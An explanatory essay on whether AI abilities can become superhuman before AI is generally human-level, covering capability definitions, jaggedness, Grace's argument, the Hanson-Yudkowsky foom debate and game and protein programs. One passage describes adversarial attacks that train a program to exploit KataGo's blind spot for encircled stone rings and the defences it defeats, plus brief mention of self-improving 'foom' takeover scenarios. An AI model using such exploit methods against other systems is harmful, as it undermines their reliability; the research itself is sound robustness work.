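# Can AI Become Superhuman Before It Becomes Generally Human-Level?

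## What do "human-level", "general" and "superhuman" mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that perform tasks which would otherwise take human thought, from playing chess to writing software. The best known today are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from enormous amounts of text. They do some things better than almost anyone but fail at others that most adults find easy. People discussing the future of AI have long assumed that researchers will first build a machine about as capable as a person, and only later one that is far more capable. The first is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the second superintelligence, or ASI. Uneven ability puts that order in doubt, because a system could in principle be far better at mathematics than every mathematician while still being unable to run a small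 project on its own.

Much of the disagreement depends on how people define these terms. "Human-level" doesn't specify which humans, "superhuman" which task or conditions, or "general" how many tasks count.

### One ability, several verdicts

Chess illustrates the problem well because it has an agreed measure of strength, the Elo rating. A player rated *d* points below an opponent can expect a share of 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) of the points, so a deficit of 200 gives about 24%. The average serious player is rated around 1500. Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human, peaked at 2882 in 2014, and the best chess programs are near 3700. By this formula, Carlsen at his peak would score less than one point in a hundred games against the best programs, though the comparison is rough because programs earn their ratings mostly against one another.

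The date when chess programs became superhuman depends on whom they had to beat. Programs could beat the many adults who barely know the rules long before they could challenge a master. They began beating strong players in the late 1980s. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat IBM's Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996 and lost the rematch 3½–2½ in 1997. That was a narrow win over one player, and Deep Blue's estimated rating of about 2850 would put it level with the best living players rather than above them. Programs running on ordinary desktop computers won decisive matches in 2005 and 2006, and since then no individual has had a realistic chance of winning.

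Whether a chess program counts as superhuman depends as much on the conditions of play as on the opponent. In 1994, three years before Deep Blue's match victory, a program called ChessGenius beat Kasparov in a game played faster than the classical time limit. Slower games can favour the human. Hydra, the most powerful chess machine of 2005, had an estimated rating above 3000, yet it lost two games and drew a third against Arno Nickel, a German correspondence chess specialist whose rating in ordinary play never exceeded 2128. Correspondence players have days for each move and usually analyse with their own software. Freestyle chess, which began in 2004, went further by letting teammates consult each other and any program they liked, and an organised group with good tools is much harder to beat than a lone champion.

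Whether an AI counts as "human-level" can also depend on its cost. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, distinguishes AI that can match a person at any cost from AI that can do so for the same cost as a person. In late 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which paid online workers average about 64%, but each puzzle cost roughly $3,000, compared with about $5 for a person. Such costs tend to fall over time. For example, Deep Blue needed custom hardware to play chess, but a phone can now play better than it did.

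Writers on AI safety use a finer scale than "human-level" and "superhuman", and chess programs have passed through most of its levels. A program is strictly infrahuman if it can do nothing that its human counterpart cannot, as chess programs were against masters in 1966. It is infrahuman if it is weaker overall but occasionally surprises its human counterpart, as they did in 1986. It is par-human when it wins some games and loses others, high-human when it plays like an exceptionally strong person, and superhuman when it always wins, which chess programs did by about 2006. The next level is "efficient", when human advice no longer improves the program's play, and chess programs were somewhere near it in 2016. A program is "strongly superhuman" if its margin is enormous or people cannot follow how it wins. "Optimal" means perfect play, which computers reached in checkers in 2007.

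These levels need not come in order. Anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so an optimal program for it is not superhuman. Leading Go programs have lost to odd strategies that would not fool a human player, so a very strong program can still make blunders a person would spot. Whether a system counts as superhuman can also depend heavily on how the task is defined. If a rule of chess changes, a human master adapts within minutes, while an engine may need new code or new training. It is therefore best to use "superhuman" in the strict sense of better than the best people at a stated task under stated conditions.

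### Performance and generality

A chess program raises no question of generality, because it does one thing. For systems that do many things, the standard reference is a grid from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rate a system on two dimensions. Performance is depth, meaning how well the system does a task compared with people. Generality is breadth, meaning the range of tasks over which it reaches a given level. The current version of their grid, slightly condensed, looks like this:

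| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and other chatbots of 2023 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers such as Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue; AlphaGo, which plays Go | None yet |
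| 5. Superhuman | Better than all people | AlphaFold; the game-playing programs AlphaZero and Stockfish | None yet (this cell is ASI) |

AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. It does this better than the world's top scientists but does nothing else, so it belongs in the narrow column at level 5. The chatbots of 2023 could attempt almost any task that involves language, but did most of them little better than an unskilled person, so they belong in the general column at level 1. One system can be superhuman but narrow while another is general but weak, because how well a system performs is a separate dimension from how wide a range of tasks it can attempt.

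Two details of the grid affect the order in which AI could reach these milestones. The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. The rating is also a minimum over *most* tasks, so a "Competent AGI" has to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks and may be superhuman at some of them. Morris and colleagues do not specify what share of tasks counts as "most". They expect it to be very high but below 100%, since individual people are generally intelligent without being good at everything.

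The grid also helps explain why people arguing about AGI often have different milestones in mind. In 2023, some researchers held that chatbots were already AGI because of their breadth alone, which corresponds to level 1. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which Morris and colleagues place at level 4. Most other definitions correspond to level 2. Someone who holds the level 1 definition thinks AGI has already arrived, while someone who holds OpenAI's expects it to be close to superhuman across a wide range of tasks.

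According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that the grid treats generality as binary, with systems either narrow or general. Their own scheme, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), has graded levels of generality. The objection is fair, because a system that masters half of all office work fits neither column well. Measurement is also a problem. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the grid, says that existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. Until such comparisons exist, placing a model in a cell will remain a matter of judgement.

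### Working definitions of AGI and ASI

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind report, uses "AGI" for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI" for one that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. For example, if tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spent ten years on a single problem, an ASI would reliably do better in a year or less.

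The experts in this comparison have only the technology of 2010. This restriction keeps the baseline fixed, because people grow more capable as their tools improve, and with no limit on tools they could match any ASI by first building one. The bar is much higher than the top cell of the 2023 grid, which requires only that a system beat every individual, so a machine could reach that cell and still fall short of this bar.

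Definitions of AGI also differ, though less visibly. Genewein and colleagues equate their AGI with the grid's "Competent" level, but the median person and the median *skilled* person can differ greatly in ability. Most adults cannot program, so a system that writes simple working code already outperforms the median adult, but the median programmer is much harder to beat. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that Hendrycks and colleagues used another standard in 2025, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. For the question of which comes first, it is enough to define AGI as AI that does at least as well as a typical person on nearly all cognitive tasks and ASI as AI that is far better than people on nearly all of them, and to note where an author uses a different standard.

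### Profiles, floors, peaks and jaggedness

A single level hides how much a system's abilities vary, so a capability profile lists the system's level on many separate abilities, each measured against a human baseline. The lowest level in the profile is called the floor and the highest is called the peak. Current language models have peaks far above the human baseline and floors well below it, a pattern called jaggedness.

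People are uneven too. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls a model jagged only to the extent that its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the typical human one. A model that was better than people by the same margin at everything would not be jagged at all. The paper illustrates this by measuring how far a model's scores are from the human average in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored 13.2 on a school mathematics competition where the human mean was 6.24 and the standard deviation was 3.5, which puts it 1.99 standard deviations above the average. On the ARC-AGI puzzles, it was 1.02 standard deviations below.

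The example shows how easily a comparison can mix human baselines. The mathematics score is relative to people the paper counts as experts, while the puzzle score is relative to a broader sample. The mathematics score would look even higher against ordinary adults. The comparison also excludes tools for both people and AI, although in practice people have calculators and search engines, and so do many AI systems.

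The word "jagged" came from research on office work. In September 2023, Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues circulated a paper describing a "jagged technological frontier", a boundary between tasks that AI does easily and tasks that look no harder but that it fails at. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, published as Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), reports their experiment with 758 knowledge workers at the Boston Consulting Group. Given 18 tasks inside the frontier, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of them, worked 25.1% faster and produced better answers than those without it. On one managerial task that the researchers had chosen to lie outside the frontier, consultants with GPT-4 were 19% less likely to reach the correct solution. Although the participants knew this kind of work well, they could not reliably tell which side of the frontier a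 task was on.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, applied "jagged" to the models themselves rather than to people using AI. *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence* (O'Toole, 2026), a note on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traces "jagged intelligence" to a post by Karpathy of 25 July 2024. Karpathy's example was a model that could solve complex mathematics problems but got wrong which of 9.11 and 9.9 is larger. Mollick replied within minutes and pointed out the earlier paper, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across the term. Karpathy also wrote in 2024, as quoted by The Indian Express, that people's knowledge and problem-solving abilities are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. Because of this correlation, "human-level" is a natural phrase for a person but an awkward one for a machine. Someone who can do graduate mathematics can nearly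 always be trusted with simpler things, but a model's success on hard tasks is much weaker evidence that it can do easy ones.

### Three readings of the question

"Can AI become superhuman before it becomes generally human-level?" can mean three different things.

On the single-ability reading, the question is whether at least one AI ability can be superhuman before AGI exists. The answer is yes, because Stockfish beats every human chess player and nobody thinks it is close to AGI.

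If "superhuman" means general superintelligence, the question is whether ASI can arrive before AGI, and the answer depends almost entirely on the definitions. If ASI means being far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, then any ASI is also at least as good as a typical person at nearly all of them, which makes it an AGI. The two could arrive on the same day, but ASI could not come first. ASI could come first only if the definition of AGI were stricter in some respect. For example, if ASI were allowed a few weaknesses and AGI none, a machine with one remaining weakness could qualify as ASI but not as AGI.

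The current dispute is about the broad-ability reading. Could AI surpass the best people across a wide range of intellectual work, or at a few abilities with very large consequences, such as AI research, while remaining worse than the typical person at enough other tasks to fall short of AGI? The 2023 grid cannot easily represent such a system, because its ratings are based on minimum performance over most tasks. A machine that was superhuman at half of all cognitive work and no better than an unskilled person at the rest would share a cell with the first version of ChatGPT, even though its effects on the world would be quite different. Morris and colleagues noted in 2023 that a system which acquired strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning might be dangerous.

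Genewein and colleagues think something like this is already under way. They describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough, and expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks from the start. But "in many respects" is looser than the strict sense of superhuman, and the claim needs checking one ability at a time, against a named baseline and under stated conditions.

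## Must some abilities become superhuman before AI is generally human-level?

Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start. An older argument, from Grace's *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (2015), leads to the same expectation without relying on facts about current models. If an AI's skills develop independently and at different rates, it will be far better than people at many of them by the time it acquires the last human skill. In Grace's example, a human-level AI built in 2015 would have been much better than people at arithmetic from its first day, because computers already were.

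Grace thought "human-level" was a misleading name for a machine at least as good as a person at everything. The name suggests that the machine would be roughly equal to people, but most of us would find it extremely superhuman.

### The argument in symbols and numbers

Suppose that AGI requires *n* abilities, and let *t*ᵢ be the date when AI reaches the typical human level in ability *i* and stays there. AGI needs all of them, so it arrives on the latest of these dates:

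T = max(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

By then, ability *i* has had T − tᵢ years to improve further. If it gains a steady gᵢ a year, it ends up gᵢ × (T − tᵢ) above the typical person. This lead is zero for the last ability to reach the typical person's level and positive for every ability that reached it earlier.

An invented example with five abilities shows how large the leads can get. Each ability's level is measured in human standard deviations above or below the median person, and the growth rates are made up.

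| Ability | Level now | Gain per year | Reaches the median | Level in year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | +4 | 1 | Four years ago | +10 |
| Mathematics | +1 | 2 | Six months ago | +13 |
| Persuasion | 0 | 1 | Now | +6 |
| Long projects | −4 | 1 | Year 4 | +2 |
| Learning on the job | −3 | 0.5 | Year 6 | 0 |

AGI arrives in year 6, when learning on the job reaches the median. Long projects are the weakest ability today, but they reach the median in year 4 because they improve twice as fast. So the ability that delays AGI may not be the one that is weakest today.

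Being better than the typical person isn't enough to be superhuman in the strict sense. If an ability followed a bell curve, the best of the world's eight billion people would be at about +6.3 standard deviations. Knowledge would pass that level a little after year 2 and mathematics before year 3, well ahead of AGI. Persuasion would fall just short of it, and long projects, at +2, would be level with roughly the top 2% of people. By this argument, early abilities must be above the typical human level when AGI arrives, but whether they are superhuman depends on how fast they grow and how far apart ordinary and exceptional people are.

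These numbers shouldn't be taken too seriously. Nobody has ever scored +13 on anything, so that figure extends the scale beyond the range of human scores. A standard deviation in mathematics also needn't be equal to one in knowledge, so we can't conclude that the machine's mathematics at +13 is more impressive than its knowledge at +10. The numbers also assume steady growth, but real abilities can speed up or stall.

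### Does the result depend on the definition of human-level?

Grace's argument applies to a machine that is at least as good as a person at every skill. AI Impacts, the project she was writing for, also considers a looser meaning of "human-level", "competitive with a human", for a machine that has some superhuman talents and lacks some human skills. Averaging the five levels is one way to make that precise. The average today is −0.4 and rises by 1.1 a year, so the machine would count as human-level in a little over four months. It would still be 3.6 standard deviations below the median at long projects then, and few people would want to employ it to replace a person.

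An average also requires someone to decide how much each ability counts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that no choice of weights is better founded than the others, so two equally plausible scoring schemes could rate the same system very differently. Dating AGI from when the last ability reaches human level avoids weights, but someone must still choose which abilities to list. If "long projects" were split into planning, remembering and recovering from mistakes, the date of AGI could move later because one of the three might lag behind the others, but it could never move earlier.

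The definition of AGI used here covers *nearly* all cognitive tasks, which weakens the result somewhat. If one ability in five were allowed to lag, AGI would arrive in year 4, with learning on the job still at −1. Knowledge and mathematics would still be far ahead, at +8 and +9. A stricter definition strengthens the result. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* reserves "full" AGI for systems at or above the level of top human experts on essentially all cognitive tasks. If that meant +3 in each ability, AGI in the example would not arrive until year 12, when knowledge would be at +16 and mathematics at +25.

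Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that AI will ever match people at everything. They expect people to keep some strengths for as long as human brains and AI systems are built differently. They also expect AI to become broadly capable without passing through a phase when its overall range of abilities is humanlike. If they are right, some tᵢ in the notation above would never come. AI would then have unlimited time to surpass people at every other ability, and AGI in the strictest sense would never arrive.

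### When a head start produces no lead

Early abilities might also stop improving near human level. People can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so an AI can never play it better. An AI that learned persuasion only by copying good human persuaders might level off near the best of them. Grace's argument works only if the early abilities can exceed the human level and something keeps improving them beyond it.

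A more serious objection is that the abilities might all arrive at once. Suppose that all five were at −3 and that in year 6 somebody discovered a method that raised every one of them to the median. Every lead would be zero, and the first AGI would match the median person in all five abilities. If the discovery raised them all to +8 instead, AI would reach AGI and become superhuman on the same day, without passing through a human-level stage.

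Whether one discovery could do this depends on what general intelligence consists of. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued about that for years, starting with blog posts in late 2008 that make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Their subject was "foom", a scenario in which an AI improves itself so quickly that a single project overtakes the rest of the world, and not which abilities would come first. But much of their disagreement was about whether broad ability is a collection of parts that people must build piece by piece, and Grace's argument depends on something close to that being true.

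### Hanson and Yudkowsky on generality

In 2008 Hanson used Douglas Engelbart as a test case for whether a few deep ideas are enough for one team to race ahead of everyone else. Engelbart had proposed in 1962 using computers to create tools that would help their makers build still better tools. In 1968 his team gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. Yudkowsky replied that success depends on how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into improving the competitor. He thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not.

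Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in 2011, this time in person. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson (2011) said the key issue was how "chunky" the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are, as opposed to insights into thinking about particular topics. One team could make its AI better at learning almost everything with a single insight, if insights that big exist. If they are all small, progress would come from many modest improvements by many teams, and nobody would get generality in one step.

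Yudkowsky's case for big chunks relied heavily on chimpanzees. People dominate them completely, and no chimpanzee can work as a scientist. He took this to suggest that a change in brain design had opened up a huge range of abilities together. Hanson credited culture instead. Language let people pass on what they had learned far more precisely than chimpanzees can, and free hands and wider travel gave them more use for that knowledge. Culture brings only small benefits until there is enough of it to accumulate, so a modest difference between brains could have had enormous effects. On this view, the abilities that separate people from chimpanzees came from generations of learning rather than all from a single change.

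They also disagreed about IQ. People who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others, which Yudkowsky took as a sign of a general underlying ability. Hanson answered that the pattern could arise because clever people have children with each other, because abilities at different tasks support one another, or because brains differ in some resource that affects every task. None of these explanations requires clever people to have specially designed brains. Yudkowsky also pointed to the invention of science, which brought progress in many fields at once. Hanson replied that science required enough people communicating with each other, but no change in the brain.

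Hanson also cited as evidence research on innovation, which finds that most of its value comes from many small improvements and that useful innovations of wide scope are rare. Intelligence has about the widest scope there is. He added that most successes in AI had come when hardware became cheap enough to give old methods more computing power. In *Irreducible Detail*, Hanson (2014) compared intelligence to codebreaking, where there seems to be no way to break every code and experts have to know many specific things about codes and their weaknesses. He thought human brains were clever mainly because they contain many powerful modules, none of them fully general, and use many of them for each task.

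In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) thought that the new version of Google DeepMind's Go program supported his side of the debate with Hanson. AlphaGo Zero had learned without any human games and had become superhuman after three days of playing against itself. DeepMind had discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go, and the program played better as a result. Its design was also simpler than that of earlier versions. Yudkowsky argued that this should not have been possible if accumulated knowledge and specialised components were as important as Hanson believed.

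In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson agreed that AlphaGo was an unusually large step but said computing had seen steps of that size before. He recalled that researchers in the 1960s had expected a machine that could play chess to be able to do anything, because they hadn't realized how many different problems there are. He also named evidence that would change his view, such as a single large innovation that greatly improved a system's performance, or proof of an important difference in design between human and other primate brains.

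AlphaGo Zero is evidence against Hanson on one point, since a simple method beat a large body of human expertise, but it is very weak evidence about whether many abilities arrive together. Yudkowsky himself accepted that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself, and that AlphaGo lacked whatever makes people general. A program that beats everyone at Go and can do nothing else is a good example of one ability becoming superhuman long before the rest.

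Language models have since provided some evidence for each side. A single training method gave them a very wide range of abilities at once, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected than to Hanson's piecemeal progress. Yet those abilities reached very different levels, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's results in school mathematics and on the ARC-AGI puzzles showed. That unevenness is enough for Grace's argument, since a general method can improve every ability without bringing them all to human level at the same time.

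It is also too late for a discovery to make *all* abilities reach the human level together, because computers passed people at arithmetic long ago and have since passed them at chess and Go. A future breakthrough could still bring all the remaining abilities up to the human level at once. So the answer to this section's question is yes for some abilities, as a matter of history more than logic. For broad or consequential abilities, the answer depends on whether they are still below the human level and whether the remaining abilities reach it together.

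### Which abilities, how far ahead and with what effect?

Grace's argument gives no reason to expect mathematical ability to come before the ability to carry out long projects, or the reverse. It would apply equally to a machine that learned to run a company before it could add. Predicting the order requires evidence about particular systems and an understanding of why their abilities are uneven.

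It also doesn't determine how large the lead will be. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, asked how long AI would take to get from an ordinary person's level to Einstein's, and noted that a common argument for "not long at all", based on brain size, doesn't work straightforwardly. In games, the time taken to pass through the human range has varied widely. Chess programs took nearly two decades to go from beating strong players to being too strong for any individual to beat. Go programs, by Yudkowsky's account, went from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human in two years. If persuasion in the invented example improved by only 0.3 standard deviations a year, it would be at +1.8 when AGI arrived, better than about 96% of people but far from superhuman.

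A large lead over humans may also matter very little. AI Impacts observes that a company may pay more for a microscope than for a worker, which makes the microscope "superhuman" in one sense, yet it has none of the traits that make people care about human-level AI. AI Impacts also warns that predictions about human-level AI may start to come true before any machine technically qualifies. An AI far better than every scientist at designing new AI systems could change a great deal while still being unable to learn an ordinary office job. Pocket calculators have been superhuman at arithmetic for decades without having a comparable effect.

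## What do calculators, Deep Blue and AlphaFold show?

Calculators took much longer to overtake people than one might expect. In the 1640s, the French mathematician Blaise Pascal built an adding machine out of numbered wheels. When a wheel passed nine, a lever pushed the next wheel forward to carry the ten, but the operator had to dial in every digit, which gave a fast human plenty of time to finish first. As late as November 1946, Kiyoshi Matsuzaki, a clerk at Japan's postal savings bureau, used an abacus to beat Thomas Wood, an American soldier with an electric calculating machine, 4–1 in a public contest in Tokyo. Matsuzaki lost only at multiplication.

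Electronic calculators went on sale in 1961. They used circuits instead of gears, so they gave the answer almost as soon as the operator entered the numbers. By the 1970s they fitted in a pocket, and nobody could match their speed at long multiplication or division. But they couldn't work out which calculation a problem called for.

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, chose its moves by searching ahead. It generated its possible moves, the replies to each, its own answers to those replies and so on, then scored the position at the end of each line with a formula that chess experts had helped to tune. It worked back from those scores to choose a move, assuming that both sides would play their best. If a single reply showed that a move was worse than one it had already examined, it dropped that move without examining the other replies, a shortcut called alpha-beta pruning.

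According to IBM's company history *Deep Blue*, the computer evaluated 200 million chess positions a second. The American Physical Society puts Kasparov's rate at about three. Deep Blue evaluated positions some 67 million times as fast but won the 1997 match by only one point, so Kasparov must have been very good at choosing which positions to consider. Deep Blue could not play draughts or any other game, and an IBM engineer had to move the pieces for it.

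### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Go was harder for this approach because it has far more legal moves per turn than chess and nobody could write a good formula for scoring a position. DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers. It learned first from human games and then by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol by four games to one. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) called Lee the best player of the previous decade. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee (DeepMind, 2017).

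AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes a network that takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A search procedure then tries out continuations, favouring moves the network rates highly and the search has not yet explored much. The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, so training adjusts the network towards the search's choices, as well as towards the actual results of the games. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

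AlphaZero started from random play and overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, though it used 5,000 specialised processors to generate its practice games. In a 100-game match, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, so search speed can't explain the result.

AlphaZero was more general than Deep Blue in one sense, since the same learning method worked for three games. However, Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, so each copy played only one. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on machine learning in games, notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

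### AlphaFold 2 and the missing human baseline

AlphaFold 2, also from DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding this shape in a laboratory, for example by scattering X-rays off crystals of the protein, can take months or years.

AlphaFold 2 first searches databases for related proteins, mostly from other species. If two positions in the amino acid chain tend to change together across species, they are probably close together in the folded protein, because a change in one often requires a matching change in the other. A neural network trained on known structures uses these clues to estimate how the amino acids lie relative to one another, then turns the estimates into positions for the atoms. AlphaFold 2 runs the result back through the network several times to refine it.

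AlphaFold 2 competed in CASP14, the 2020 round of a contest held every two years. Entrants receive protein sequences and predict structures that laboratories have found, or will soon find, but have not yet published. AlphaFold 2's median error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best entry. Its median score on the contest's main accuracy scale, which runs from 0 to 100, was 92.4. Researchers informally regard a score of about 90 as comparable with laboratory results.

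Nobody can predict protein structures by hand nearly as accurately as AlphaFold 2, so there was no human champion to beat. It beat rival programs and teams of specialists who combined such programs with their own judgement. Entries were scored against the structure found in the laboratory, so they could match that structure but could not score higher by being more accurate. The 2023 grid's rating of AlphaFold as better than all people is fair only if those people must work from the sequence alone, without running experiments.

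AlphaFold 2 also had limits within its own field. It predicted static structures for proteins that may change shape as they work, and it was less accurate when the databases held few related sequences.

### How long did machines take to cross the human range?

Game programs started below champion level. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the first program of beginner strength to 1957 and the first superhuman one to 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached a rating of 2902, compared with Kasparov's 2851. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) settles on 2017 as the date for superhuman play, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player.

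The table adds three tasks. The StarCraft figure comes from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020). The figure for ImageNet, a test of labelling photographs, comes from a summary by AI Impacts (2020). The poker figure comes from *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that took up a question AI Impacts had posed.

| Task | From | To | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
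| Chess | Beginner (1957) | Superhuman (2006) | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner (before 1987) | Superhuman (2017) | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | Beginner | High professional | About 21 years |
| Poker (limit Texas hold 'em) | Above average (1997) | Superhuman (2015) | 18 years |
| ImageNet | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

Only the chess and Go figures cover the whole range from beginner to superhuman, and their starting dates are uncertain. The 1957 chess rating comes from a graph whose sources AI Impacts could not find, and the early Go levels are informed guesses. The ImageNet figure covers a much narrower range, from an untrained person to a trained one, so its three years are not directly comparable with the 49 years for chess.

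How fast progress looks can depend on where you start measuring. The blog Slate Star Codex, which contrasted Yudkowsky's expectation of a fast crossing with Grace's data, described the same progress in Go in two ways. Programs took twenty years to go from losing to children, even with a heavy handicap in the program's favour, to beating everyone in the world. But they took six months to go from never having won a professional game to beating a champion decisively, so anyone who watched only professional matches would have had very little warning.

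Chess programs also kept improving after they passed the best people, but only at chess. The top rating on the list that AI Impacts used rose from 2902 in 2006 to 3558 in 2020. By the Elo formula, the top program of 2006 would be expected to score only about 2% of the points against the top program of 2020. If Grace's argument is right, an ability that arrives early should show this kind of growing lead.

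### How a superhuman Go program loses

Go programs had a serious weakness that years of ordinary play had not revealed. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, much as AlphaZero did. The adversary practised against fixed copies of KataGo and could use its network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

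The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo searched ten million steps per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

Yet human amateurs beat the adversary easily, because it was not good at Go. Go players capture stones by surrounding them. The adversary led KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring, a danger KataGo consistently misjudged. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A Go expert on the research team learned the trick from the game records and, without a computer's help, used it to win more than 90% of games against a KataGo bot online. The expert won even after giving the bot nine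 extra stones at the start, a head start with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The original adversary then failed to win any of 50 games against an updated version, but after more training it won 47% of games against a similar version running far more search. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences and broke all of them:

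- **More practice on ring positions.** A new adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, even at 65,536 steps of search per move.
- **Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence.** The resulting program beat all the earlier adversaries but lost 81% of games at 512 steps to a new one, which had used less than 5% as much computing power as the defender. More search helped against that adversary, which won only 4% of games at 4,096 steps. The final adversary from the nine rounds still won 42% at 65,536.
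- **A different type of neural network.** Tseng and colleagues built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a design that processes the board differently from KataGo's network. An adversary won 78% of games against it at 65,536 steps.

Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, which people can easily teach a novice to defend against. KataGo is therefore superhuman on average against the opponents it normally meets, but not in every case. Under the strict definition, the stated conditions must include who the opponents are and whether they have had a chance to look for weaknesses.

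These results also weaken a common way of showing that a program is superhuman. Silver and colleagues tested AlphaZero against other programs, not people, so the claim that it is superhuman is an inference from two facts, that Stockfish beats people and that AlphaZero beats Stockfish. Such inferences are usually reliable in ordinary play, but amateurs beat the adversary even though it beat KataGo and KataGo beats professionals.

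The comparison is somewhat unfair, because nobody can play endless practice games against a frozen copy of a human champion, and such a copy would probably have weaknesses too. But a real champion who lost a ring of stones this way would be on guard in the next game, while a program with a fixed network keeps making the same mistake until someone retrains it.

### How far does the precedent reach?

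Calculators, Deep Blue and AlphaFold confirm that a single ability can be superhuman before AGI. Fletcher and Khan (2026) point out in *Pathways to AGI* that machines have been superhuman at narrow tasks such as retrieving information and complex calculation for decades without anyone calling them AGI. But these cases provide little evidence about whether AI can surpass people across a broad range of work before AGI, because these systems were narrow from the start and none became general by getting better at its task.

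AlphaFold somewhat supports the other half of the second reading, about a few abilities with very large consequences. By 2022 predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins had been released, and two of AlphaFold's makers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A system can evidently change a field of science without being remotely general. But scientists still decided which proteins mattered and what to do with the predictions.

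These cases do not show that superhuman abilities will always remain isolated. Engineers built each system for one kind of task and had to build or train another system for the next. A single language model can write code, translate, solve mathematics problems and answer questions about law, and it can be very good at several of these. It can also combine these abilities, for example by reading a scientific paper, deriving a formula from it and writing a program to test the formula. Deep Blue and AlphaFold could not combine abilities in this way. If enough of a language model's abilities were superhuman, it would be an example of the broad-ability reading, which no number of separate chess and Go programs could be.

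The Go results may be a better guide to language models than the rest of this history. Go should be a good place to build a system without exploitable weaknesses, because it has fixed rules, a limited choice of moves and programs far stronger than any person. Tseng and colleagues could not build one, and they expect it to be even harder in open-ended work.

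## Are language models superhuman in knowledge and speed?

A language model can answer questions about contract law, organic chemistry and medieval history, and it reads and writes much faster than people. Knowledge and speed need separate evidence, because a system could have one without the other.

### How much do they know?

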